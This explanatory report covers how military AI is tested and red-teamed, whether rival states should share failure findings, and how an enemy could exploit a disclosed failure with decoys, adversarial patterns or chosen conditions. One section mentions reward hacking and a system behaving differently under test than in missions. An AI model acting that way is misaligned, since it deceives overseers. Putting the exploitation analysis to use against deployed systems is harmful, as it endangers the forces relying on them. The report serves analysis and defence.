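# Test Findings on Military AI Failures and What They Reveal to a Rival

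## What does a test of a military AI system record?

Armed forces test weapons before relying on them. When a weapon contains artificial intelligence, much of that work goes into finding the lighting, viewing angles and decoys that cause the software to mistake one thing for another. Test and evaluation (T&E), the work of measuring what a military system does and judging whether it is fit for use, produces many records. Commanders need them to know when to trust a system, and engineers need them to repair it. A rival would want them too, because it could try to create the conditions in which the weapon fails. That makes it awkward for hostile states to warn each other about unreliable AI, even where both would gain from the warning. How awkward depends first on what the records contain.

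### The systems and their errors

Target recognition software identifies objects in images or other sensor data. The best-known American example is Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, Maven identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. Autonomous navigation software steers a drone or vehicle without a person at the controls. Decision-support software gathers information from many sources and proposes what to do. Its main attraction is speed. According to *Beyond Targeting*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, one US Army corps used the Maven Smart System to do targeting work with 20 people that took 2,000 in 2003.

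Errors are easiest to count in target recognition. Suppose testers show a recogniser 1,000 images, 50 of which contain a missile launcher, and it flags 100 images, 40 of them correctly. It has missed 10 launchers and raised 60 false alarms. Its accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is (40 + 890)/1,000, or 93%. Its recall, the share of real launchers it found, is 40/50, or 80%. Its precision, the share of alarms that were real, is 40/100, or 40%. The accuracy figure would mislead anyone who had to act on the alarms, since most of them were false. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), the Pentagon's main public guidance on testing such systems during development, gives a more extreme example, a program that always predicts "no terrorist attack" and would be 99.99999% accurate but useless.

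A recogniser that sorts objects into several classes can also find an object but misclassify it, for example by labelling a tank as a bus. Most recognisers attach a confidence score to each answer, and that score can also be wrong. Scores are calibrated when, for example, answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. An operator who sees a low score knows to look again, but a wrong answer with a high score comes without that warning.

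Wrong decisions are harder to score, since people may disagree about the right one. In a 2025 Air Force experiment, AI tools drafted battle plans for human staff, and Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude gave the example of a plan that matched an infrared-guided weapon to a target under cloud. A reviewer would have to know the weapon to catch that mistake.

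### Stages of testing, and the red team

Developmental testing comes first and runs alongside the engineering. Testers examine the training data, then the model alone, then the model inside the weapon. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the finished system in realistic missions, without the contractor's hand-picked crew. Live-fire testing examines what happens under attack and, according to Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, gives the most weight to vulnerabilities that could kill the users. The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent weapons testing office, oversees the operational and live-fire stages and publishes reports on them. It set out rules for AI in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a system may not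 track its performance in operations, so good results at one stage may not carry over to the next.

In ordinary testing, testers measure performance under a spread of conditions (range, weather, viewing angle) and infer what happens in between. This works if behaviour changes smoothly from one test point to the next, as it does for most machinery. Machine-learning models often do not behave this way, so the Department of Defense guidebook calls for characterising the worst case separately.

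A red team is a group of testers who play the enemy and search for ways to make a system fail. They use the result of each test to choose the next, looking for what the guidebook calls "failure modes lurking between the design points of a traditional test plan". A failure mode is a repeatable way a system goes wrong under identifiable conditions. Software can automate much of the search, provided testers have a simulation they trust. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called SABER to build a red team for battlefield AI.

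Sampling records how often the system errs across the conditions its owners expect, while red-teaming records particular conditions that make it fail. Some of those conditions are so odd that they might never arise by accident, and red-teaming gives little evidence of how often they would.

### Failures nobody foresaw

With conventional software, an engineer writes the procedure and can reread it when the software fails. In machine learning, the engineer supplies examples and a way of scoring answers, and training adjusts the model's numerical parameters until the scores improve. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and they have no plain meaning that a tester could check against a specification.

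The guidebook explains the difficulty of testing by comparison with aircraft. Engineers know from physics that an aircraft's behaviour changes abruptly near the speed of sound, so they test there with care. Most machine-learning models come with no theory that predicts where such changes will occur. Regions of poor performance can be scattered throughout the operating range, and a very small change in the input can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Testers may struggle to repeat a failure because they cannot recreate the input exactly. Errors do not follow a bell curve, and extreme ones are fairly common, especially on inputs far from the bulk of the training data.

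Some failures appear only once a model is integrated with the rest of the system or used in the real world. A dirty camera lens or a new hardware component can cause one. Performance also drifts when enemies change their tactics, even if the software stays the same.

### One finding, field by field

A failure finding is a test record that states which version of the system was tested, the condition under which it failed, what it did wrong, how often and, where known, why. The most widely quoted public example comes from the US Air Force, and comparing it with this list shows how much a useful finding has to contain.

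In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program, as reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well at spotting a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. Testers then had it look for several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its own confidence was 90%.

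A test record includes the system's version, but Simpson did not name the program or give a build number. The version matters more for AI than for most equipment because every retraining changes a model's performance by an amount that nobody can generally predict, so a finding about one version may not be true of the next.

The public account gives plenty of detail about the test conditions, but the sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so an outsider cannot tell which of them caused the failure. A proper finding would require varying them one at a time.

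Simpson did not specify what the program got wrong. "Not accurate" could mean that it missed missiles, saw missiles that were not there, or mislabelled them. He was more exact about its misplaced confidence, as the program rated its own accuracy 65 percentage points higher than it was.

The Air Force did not release the number of images behind the program's 25% accuracy rate. If the testers used 20 images and the program got 5 right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 11% to 47%. With 2,000 images at the same rate, the interval narrows to between 23% and 27%.

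A test record can include a suspected cause. Simpson blamed the training data. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, explained that a model becomes brittle when it has seen too many images of one type from one vantage point and too few of others. That is plausible, but failures seldom have a single cause. When Cummings analysed two self-driving car accidents, including one in which a car dragged a pedestrian, she found faults at every level she examined: oversight, design, maintenance and testing.

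Later accounts of the Air Force test, such as the one in Military Times, repeat the same two figures without reporting whether the Air Force retrained the program or how it performed afterward. Military Times describes the 25% as accuracy in "real conditions", which goes further than Simpson did. Better figures are available for Maven. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put its accuracy at roughly 60%, against 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are two years old and describe versions that the Pentagon has probably replaced.

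### Passing the test anyway

A clean record can mislead as badly as a poor one, most simply because the model may have been lucky. A model that fails in 1% of situations has a 37% chance of passing 100 independent tests in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and 100 tests cover only a tiny fraction of the situations a weapon might meet. Under the guidebook, testers should therefore establish that a model reached its right answers for the right reasons, for instance by finding which parts of an image led to the result.

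Misalignment is the deeper reason a system can pass a test and still be unusable. A system is misaligned when training gives it an objective that differs from what its commanders want. The guidebook gives the hypothetical example of a chemical-weapons detector whose contractor is rewarded for a high probability of detection. Training then penalizes missed attacks heavily, and the detector raises so many false alarms that soldiers cannot use it. It would still pass any test that scored only detection.

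Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, makes this worse. Such a model may "reward hack", collecting the reward without doing the intended job. The guidebook notes that the reward function is also the natural measure for testing the finished model. Testers who use it are judging the system by the same flawed definition of success that it has learned to exploit. A sufficiently capable system might also be able to tell a test from a real mission and behave differently in each, in which case the record would describe only its behavior under test.

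### Whether projects keep such records

All this assumes that someone is looking, which the GAO review of October 2026 partly addresses. The review covered "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, which a 2021 memo summarized in six tenets. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memo does not have the force of a department instruction (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

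In the summer of 2025, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether there would be any. Six had identified operational risks. The other four had not, perhaps because their systems were safe or at an early stage (as some were), or because nobody had searched thoroughly.

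Two of the written answers bear on failure findings. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned site's digest of the review, reports an Air Force complaint that vendors' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data and algorithms. Without access to these, a tester can still record that a model failed but will have trouble recording why. A Marine Corps respondent said that the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems.

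The projects also had little support. The department had filled three of ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan remained unfinished that April. It accepted GAO's recommendations to give the coordinating council a charter and to address the staffing. GAO cautioned that ten projects out of at least 378 cannot represent the whole department, and the survey measured adherence to guidance rather than the quality of testing.

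### Findings, methods and summaries

A state that wanted to tell a rival about its AI failures could share three things. The first is its findings, the records described above, which give the system's version, the test condition, the behaviour, how often it occurred and its cause. In the Air Force case, these would be the images, the angles and the error counts for a named program.

A test record could reveal methods for producing findings, such as test designs, search software, scoring rules, and advice on when to distrust an average. The guidebook is one example, and the Pentagon has cleared it for unlimited public release, so Chinese and Russian testers can already read it.

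It could instead hand over summaries, which are findings that someone has cut down or merged. A sanitised finding is a single record with identifying or exploitable detail removed. An aggregated result combines many tests into one figure, such as Maven's 60%.

These categories overlap. A rival learns little about how to act against Maven from a score of "60% overall", but "below 30% in bad weather" includes a condition, which makes it close to a finding. The Pentagon's guidebook warns acquisition teams that even a public request for bids on an AI system, which contains no test results, can disclose gaps in current capabilities to adversaries.

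## Why would a state tell a rival where its AI fails?

A military that worries about what a request for bids might disclose will be reluctant to describe its failures to a rival. Even so, some researchers in arms control and AI policy argue that limited openness between rivals would make both safer. A state that already knows that a rival's system malfunctions may believe an incident was an accident. If rivals warn each other about faults their systems share, both may have fewer accidents.

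Diplomats call steps like this confidence-building measures, which are voluntary actions that rival states take to reduce misunderstanding and accidental conflict. The United States and the Soviet Union used them regularly after the Cuban Missile Crisis. They agreed on a hotline between their leaders within a year of the crisis, and in 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres by warships and set up regular consultations. Neither agreement required either country to disclose a weapon's weaknesses.

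### Believing that it was an accident

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre ask what a government should conclude if a foreign autonomous system fires on its forces. The shot could be a signal from the other side's leaders or a mistake. Governments already face this uncertainty with human crews, who do not always act on orders, but software adds to it. A ship's captain who is told to defend a territorial claim can use judgment to avoid starting a war. An autonomous system follows its programming even where its commanders would have wanted something else, so it can do something nobody intended without malfunctioning.

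If a military AI fires by mistake, its owner will call the shot a malfunction. It would say the same after a deliberate attack, so the statement alone gives a rival little reason to believe it. In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) propose a way to make such statements more credible. Sarah Shoker and Alan Hickey worked at OpenAI, and Andrew Reddie and Leah Walker at the University of California, Berkeley. They note that a single general-purpose model can summarise intelligence, select targets or automate cyber operations, so a rival who learns that a military has one learns little about its purpose. States can also bluff about their AI, and Shoker and colleagues doubt that states will commit to rules without test evidence. Red teams and evaluations would supply some of that evidence, but nobody has time to prompt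 a model with trillions of parameters until it has shown everything it can do.

Shoker and colleagues next propose that signatories of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding statement the United States launched in 2023, exchange red-team insights and evaluation results. Governments could also observe a model's behaviour in joint red-team exercises, much as diplomats hold war games. With enough trust, they might eventually exchange their red teams' prompts. Developers would also disclose known vulnerabilities in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and limits. If one of those vulnerabilities later caused an incident, the owner's claim of a malfunction "may be more credible", and the other side would have less reason to escalate.

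An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a shooting by a rival's AI system was an accident. The owner's denial that it was deliberate does not change those odds, because the owner would deny it either way. Now suppose the owner had disclosed a year earlier that the system mistakes fishing boats for patrol craft in low sun, and the shooting fits that description. If half of the system's accidental shootings would fit it, but only one in twenty deliberate attacks would, the match is ten times as likely after an accident. The odds of an accident become 10 to 4, or about 71%.

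All of that gain comes from the detail. A warning that the system "sometimes misidentifies vessels" would fit almost any shooting, deliberate or not, and would leave the estimate near 20%. The low sun and the fishing boats make the excuse believable, but they are also what an attacker would most like to know. A dishonest state could also disclose a weakness and then attack under the conditions it had described. If the rival suspects this and thinks 40% of deliberate attacks would fit the description, the same disclosure raises its estimate of the probability of an accident to only about 24%.

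### What a test result gives away

Shoker and colleagues note that even allies sometimes hesitate to share information that could reveal the architecture of a military capability. They argue that red-team and evaluation results are less likely to reveal how developers built a model, because the results concern its behaviour. As a sign that people accept this trade-off, they cite a public exercise at the DefCon hacker conference in 2023, where several AI labs, in partnership with the White House, let attendees red-team their models.

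They are probably right that test results reveal little about how a system is built. Nobody could rebuild the Air Force's missile-spotting program from the public account of its failure. But an enemy who wants to hide missiles from the program only needs to know when it fails, and can learn that from a failure finding. Keeping the architecture secret makes a system harder to copy and denies an attacker some tools, but it does little to protect the system once its owner has disclosed the conditions under which it fails.

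DefCon is also a poor guide to weapons. Members of the public could already type prompts into many commercial chatbots, so the exercise gave attackers little new access. A rival can seldom test a military target recogniser itself, so each disclosed result could reveal a failure that it would struggle to find. Exchanging prompts would be the most revealing part of the proposal, because a successful red-team prompt is the input that makes the model fail. Shoker and colleagues reserve this exchange for parties that have established trust.

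Shoker and colleagues' most concrete proposal is an exchange among signatories of the American declaration. It would not reach China, the rival that matters most to Washington, which responded to the declaration with an alternative initiative. The exchange would therefore run mainly between friendly states, where a malfunction is least likely to start a war. As an example of cooperation between enemies, Shoker and colleagues cite Russia, which kept notifying the United States of missile launches during its invasion of Ukraine. A launch notice keeps the other side from mistaking a test for an attack without revealing how to stop the missile. Arms control treaties have gone further and required the two sides to exchange telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight.

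### Helping a rival's weapons work

A state that warns a rival about a common fault might prevent an accident in which it would have been the victim. Armed forces that train similar software on scarce military data are likely to run into similar trouble. If one side reports that a recogniser stays confident after a change of sensor, the other can check its own recognisers for the same fault without knowing which program had it.

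Competition makes accidents with military AI more likely. Horowitz and Scharre describe a "race to the bottom" in which each state cuts its testing short because it expects the other to field new weapons first. A state that saw signs of serious testing by its rival would have less reason to do so.

But a weapon that has fewer accidents is usually a better weapon. Imbrie and Kania (2019), in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*, write that collaboration on AI safety and security can reduce accidents and miscalculation among great powers, but may also let competitors field AI-enabled systems more quickly and effectively. They leave open how much different countries care about reliability when they decide to field a weapon, and the effect of helping a rival test depends on this. The help prevents accidents if the rival would field an unreliable system anyway, but it speeds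 up deployment if the rival is holding the system back until it works.

The evidence on China does not settle which case applies. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reports that Chinese experts appear worried about weak testing practices and standards in the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, and about whether it can develop trustworthy AI. A military with these problems may have more accidents if it uses AI anyway, which is a reason to share test findings with it, but it also has more to learn from a rival with better testers, which is a reason not to.

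Horowitz and Scharre face the same difficulty with a much more modest proposal, that states publish their testing processes but withhold technical detail about capabilities. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, encouraging other countries to conduct strict reviews without releasing its own. Yet if the measure succeeds, adversaries learn to test better and may field better weapons. Sharing only high-level descriptions of bureaucratic process would reduce that danger, but presumably also the safety benefit, since a description too general to help a rival test its weapons will not prevent many accidents. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether a rival's reliable weapons or its unsafe ones are the greater threat. The answer probably depends on how likely war is. When two navies meet with no wish to fight, a faulty enemy drone is mainly a hazard,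 but once they are fighting, its faults help the defender.

Horowitz and Scharre offer their other ideas as starting points for study, not as recommendations. These include joint civilian research on AI safety, markings that show how autonomous a vehicle is, and areas closed to autonomous systems. Another is an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how drones and robotic ships behave near each other, and each side could check the other's compliance by observing that behaviour, without inspecting any code. None of these measures would require a state to reveal how a particular system fails. The precedents for such agreements are mixed. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued.

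### What American and Chinese experts agreed

Much of the contact on this subject happens in Track II dialogues, which are meetings of academics and others who do not speak for their governments. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security since October 2019, according to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. These talks commit no government to anything, so they carry little risk but cannot achieve much by themselves.

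Another of these dialogues produced the most relevant text on testing. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarizes a white paper that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed in December 2024, after nearly two years of discussion and revision. CNAS published the summary, but the group wrote the 22 practices. Former military, diplomatic and intelligence officials attended earlier meetings, and the international delegation included Russians.

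The drafters want every test plan to cover how results will reach "all relevant stakeholders". These stakeholders appear to be people on the state's own side, not foreigners. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), a fuller unsigned version of the same list, follows this point with a sentence on oversight by the commanders who deploy the system and by civilian leaders.

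The drafters favor openness with other countries about testing procedures. They would have states publish aspects of how they test, and consider releasing their documentation standards, their criteria for deciding how rigorous a test must be, and their criteria for grading the severity of possible accidents, but they don't include test results in this list. They also say governments should "share lessons learned" from developing and deploying military AI, which could include a failure finding but doesn't commit any government to sharing one.

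The drafters also propose standards for investigating "high consequence incidents" in exercises or operations. These might determine which incidents deserve an inquiry, whether it may extend beyond national jurisdiction, and how much to disclose afterwards. As with publication, they make allowance for classified information. Experts from rival countries could therefore agree that states should consider opening their test procedures and setting rules for what follows an accident, while leaving each state in control of its own results.

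### The talks of 2026

Governments have done less. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) also reports that the two militaries promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The White House described the AI agreement in nearly the same words as Xinhua, but followed President Trump in calling AI "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. A Beijing analyst quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)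 nevertheless saw the emphasis on working-level and military contacts as an effort to make stability more durable.

A near miss may have pushed the two sides towards the channel. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published by the Chinese business news site Huxiu, retells a CNN story about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used an AI chatbot that spring to process intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it did not hold up. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before negotiators met in New York to prepare the summit. The link is an inference from those dates, and neither government had confirmed it. The commentary adds that the two sides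 had yet to settle who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security, and whether one side alone can set the threshold for notifying the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither government has explained how that would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding could make it harder for a state to blame a malfunction, because a rival has less reason to believe that software acted alone if a person approves every major action. But the cargo ship case shows that people can start an operation because of a machine's error.

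The September statements cover risks, benefits and incidents, and Bessent's account covers who makes the decision. Neither covers test findings. An official could raise a finding in the dialogue, which exists to exchange views on risks, but neither government has committed to doing so.

### Reporting an incident and disclosing a weakness

The channel is for incidents, and a state gives away much less by reporting an incident than by disclosing a weakness that nobody has yet exploited. After a shooting, the rival usually knows where and when it happened and what the weapon did. The report adds that the shooting was unintended. Disclosing an unexploited weakness tells the rival under what condition the system fails and what it then does wrong, and the rival may have known neither.

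If American forces had boarded the cargo ship, Beijing would have seen it, and Washington could have explained that a chatbot had invented the evidence. That explanation would have been fairly believable without any earlier exchange of test results, because everyone knows that chatbots invent things. Common knowledge of common faults can therefore serve some of the purpose that Shoker and colleagues assign to specific disclosures, but it would not help with the odd failures that only a red team finds. Nobody boarded the ship, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson claimed not to know about the matter. Reporting the near miss would have told Beijing of an error it had not seen and of how American analysts use AI, so it would have revealed nearly as much as disclosing a weakness.

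An incident report can also become a failure finding if it explains the cause. If a state reports that its drone fired because low sun made a fishing boat look like a patrol craft, an enemy can wait for the same conditions. The state could instead report within the hour only that the drone fired by mistake, which reveals little, and withhold the cause until its engineers have repaired the fault.

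A state that waits until a crisis to disclose a fault does so when it has the most reason to lie. A weakness disclosed in advance is easier to believe, partly because admitting it exposes the state. Disclosure is safer once engineers have repaired the fault, but a repaired fault cannot explain what the weapon does afterward. The disclosures that would help most in a crisis are therefore about unrepaired faults in weapons still in service.

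## How does a recorded failure become a way to defeat the weapon?

An unrepaired fault may do little harm while it shows up only by chance. Suppose a recogniser misses most vehicles in one rare kind of light. Its owner loses only a few targets because that light is rare. An enemy who learns of the fault can wait for that light or imitate it, and the same software then fails most of the time.

### Chance conditions and chosen ones

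The failure rate in a test report is an average over the conditions in which the system might operate. If p(c) is how often a condition c occurs, and f(c) is how often the system fails in it, the expected failure rate is the sum over all conditions:

F = Σ p(c) f(c)

A system might fail 80% of the time in a condition that occurs in 1% of engagements, and 1% of the time in all other conditions. Its expected failure rate would be 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0179, or 1.79%, which many commanders would accept.

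An informed enemy can change how often each condition occurs, though it cannot change f(c). In the formula, it replaces p with a distribution q that it chooses, limited by its resources. If it can create the bad condition in 70% of engagements, the failure rate becomes 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.01 = 56.3%, about 31 times the tested figure. The fault looked tolerable because the bad condition originally occurred in only 1% of engagements, but that rarity gives no protection against an enemy that can create the condition on purpose.

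A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons requires DOT&E to judge whether testers have met its standards in realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, quotes this rule to argue that testers should consider attacks on AI alongside every other threat. The tested rate may therefore already include some jamming and decoys. But testers have to guess the enemy's tactics, and an enemy who has read the results will choose different ones.

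*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports a similar calculation for software that screens out manipulated inputs before a model acts on them. When the screen wrongly rejects 1% of genuine inputs, the system's expected accuracy is 91.75% if one input in 1,000 is an attack and 71.63% if 99 in 100 are. A stricter screen, which wrongly rejects 5% of genuine inputs, gives 88.53% and 91.51% respectively. The better setting depends on how common attacks are, so an owner who tunes the system for rare attacks may choose the wrong setting for war.

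Engineers can also try to do without p. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) divides operating conditions into scenarios and calculates a limit on the probability of error that holds for any order of scenarios. Against an enemy, this limit is more useful than an average, but it covers only the scenarios that engineers thought to include.

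### What the search would have cost

An enemy that has the finding also doesn't have to discover the condition under which the weapon fails. A countermeasure is anything an enemy does to make a weapon fail, such as jamming, using decoys or altering appearance. Suppose exactly one of 200 candidate countermeasures works, and each is equally likely to be the one. An enemy that tries them in random order needs (200 + 1)/2, or about 100, attempts on average, but only one if it has the finding.

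In real trials, the right countermeasure might work only 80% of the time, so the enemy would sometimes try it, see it fail and cross it off the list. Counting the times the enemy has to start the list again, the average rises to about 150 attempts. The system also fails 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, so roughly one useless countermeasure in every 100 will seem to have worked. The testers have already run the repeated trials needed to tell which countermeasures work.

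An enemy's failed attempts to defeat the weapon may not show it how to improve. Like a tester, an attacker often cannot infer how a machine-learning system behaves between the points it has tried. If the attacker can see only whether the missile hit, a countermeasure that almost works looks the same as one that does nothing.

The fewer countermeasures that work against a weapon, the more testing a finding saves an enemy. If 20 of the 200 worked, an enemy trying them at random would need fewer than 10 attempts on average to find one. When many things can fool a weapon, an enemy will soon find one of them anyway, so disclosing one does the owner little harm. The damaging disclosures reveal odd, isolated failures in otherwise reliable systems, which are the failures a red team exists to find.

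An enemy's chance of defeating a weapon also depends on how many attempts it gets. Hoffman's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (2021), a CSET study of machine learning in network defence, cites a calculation by Sven Krasser of the security company CrowdStrike. If a detector catches 99% of attacks, an attacker with 500 tries has a better than 99% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993). With ten tries, the chance is under 10%. Hackers can often probe a network repeatedly, but Hoffman points out that encounters with autonomous weapons might be episodic. An army that can seldom practise against a weapon has more to gain from someone else's test results.

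### Which parts of the record matter

The condition is the most valuable field in the record, because without it the enemy can neither change q nor skip the search. Even a vague description that narrows 200 candidates to 20 cuts the average search from about 100 attempts to about 10.

An enemy can use the failure rate to judge how much to risk on the condition under which the weapon fails. A commander deciding whether to send a column across open ground would want to know whether a trick works eight times in ten or only two. The number of tests behind the rate matters for the same reason, as with the Air Force's 25% figure.

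The enemy learns from the recorded error how to exploit the weakness. It can hide vehicles from a recogniser that misses them, or make a weapon waste ammunition if its recogniser detects vehicles that are not there. If the record also shows that the wrong answers came with high confidence, the enemy knows that the operator will probably get no warning.

An enemy who knows why a system failed can predict failures that the testers never recorded. If the missile-spotting program failed because its training images came from too few vantage points, other unfamiliar views might also defeat it, and might still do so after an update that left the training data unchanged. Knowing the program's version number does not help the enemy design a countermeasure, but without it the enemy cannot be sure that the countermeasure still works.

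The files attached to a failure record can be more useful to an enemy than the record itself. An enemy who has the test images, for example, could look for failures that the testers missed. The National Academies warn that seeing the training and test data, without altering them, gives an enemy an important tool for making a system fail in service, even if it passed its tests. They want developers to keep the model, the test data and the testing tools isolated.

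### False alarms and wrong decisions

The f in the formula can count any kind of error, including false alarms, though missed targets are the most obvious. An enemy who knows what causes a recogniser to raise false alarms can use it as a decoy. In an invented example, analysts can check 50 alarms a day and normally receive 10 real ones and 20 false, so they check them all. If decoys add 170 false alarms, the analysts can check only a quarter of the total, and on average seven or eight of the ten real targets go unexamined, even though the recogniser flagged all ten.

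Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues expect decoys to tie up a defender's staff in this way until the staff have to ignore the AI (*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute). The study did not test the idea, and it adds that the decoys would give the defender new examples for retraining the AI.

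Lost trust may be the more lasting damage. Hoffman cites a 2015 allegation that the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky had uploaded doctored files to VirusTotal, a service that security firms share, so that its competitors' products would flag legitimate files as malicious. If an attacker can cause similar errors in a weapon, its operators will switch it off, so the attacker doesn't need to defeat it.

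Wrong decisions are harder to induce on purpose, but the enemy may not have to touch the software. The Air Force's experimental planning tools once matched an infrared-guided weapon to a target under cloud. An enemy who knew the tools tended to make this mistake could exploit it by waiting for overcast days to move. Sabotage can go further. In one of Hoffman's examples, an attacker tampers with the training of a program that defends a computer network, and the program responds to an intrusion by connecting the infected machine to others instead of isolating it.

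Interfering with a rival's AI for military decision-making can cause failures that nobody planned and so escalate a conflict by accident, according to a CSET policy brief. Leaders who discover that someone has compromised their AI may also doubt whether their other critical systems still work, and escalate deliberately if war seems close. These risks should deter an enemy who wants to avoid war, but a third party might want one. The chatbot's false report about the Chinese cargo ship was an accident, but someone who knew what produces such reports could try to provoke another.

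### What limits exploitation

The worked example assumes that the enemy can create the condition in 70% of engagements, and the result depends on that figure. If the enemy could do so in only 5%, the failure rate would be just under 5%, which is nearly three times the tested rate but would not decide a war.

A rival can easily exploit some of the conditions that cause failures. It can wait for bad weather, and Russia has laid car tyres on parked bombers, apparently to confuse missiles that compare images. Other conditions are impractical to create. Zhang and colleagues calculated patterns that hid vehicles almost perfectly in digital images, then tested printed versions by filming a Jeep from a drone. Above about 100 feet the patterns stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve them. They concluded that hiding something from an aircraft at a realistic distance would probably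 require patterns at least the size of football fields. The attacker also cannot choose the aircraft's viewing angle.

More recent work has not closed the gap. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) limited its designs to colours that a particular printer could reproduce and to a vehicle's flat surface. Its trial with printed decals detected no effect, but could rule out only a success rate above 13.3%. Simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the decals may have worked at about that low rate. Both studies tested patterns calculated to fool a model. They provide less evidence about recorded failures in ordinary conditions, such as fog or an unusual viewing angle, because those failures do not depend on a camera picking out fine detail.

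An enemy's attempt to fool the weapon can also reveal the enemy. In simulation, a corner reflector, a cheap metal shape that bounces radar waves straight back, degraded Zhang and colleagues' radar recogniser, but it also shows up as a bright spot that can prompt a closer look. *VFACamou* (2026) notes that patterns that fool software tend to be conspicuous to people, and presents camouflage meant to deceive both.

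A weapon usually gets more than one look at its target. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, at 30 frames a second, an attack that succeeds on 99% of video frames still leaves one correct detection every 3.3 seconds, enough for good software to track a vehicle. But this assumes that errors in successive frames are unrelated. A failure caused by low sun will probably last as long as the sun stays low, so the real gaps between detections could be much longer.

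Additional sensors help more, because a trick that fools a camera seldom fools a radar. Suppose that the camera in the worked example works alongside a radar that independently misses 10% of targets in any condition, and that either can raise the alarm. The informed enemy's chance of being missed falls from 56.3% to 5.6%, but the false alarms of both sensors add up. Sensors can also fail together. Zhang and colleagues examine the 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle. Two of the car's three sensor systems failed to identify her. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in 5.6 seconds, and each time it discarded its record of her movement.

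In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, people can look at only a small share of the sensor data, so they review what the software flags. They can catch a false alarm, but they never see a target that the software missed. Their review of flagged items is also unreliable. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report, argues that under real operating conditions supervision turns into rubber-stamping, because people defer to the machine and have too little time. A senior analyst did catch the cargo ship error, but only after aircraft had taken off.

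Software updates can make a finding obsolete. When Zhang and colleagues put simulated reflectors on vehicles in radar images, their recogniser's score for finding and naming vehicles fell from 57 to 32 out of 100. Retraining on such images raised it to 56. They estimate that once somebody has noticed the attack, developing a fix takes days to weeks and installing it takes hours. But noticing can depend on luck, particularly when the attack makes something disappear.

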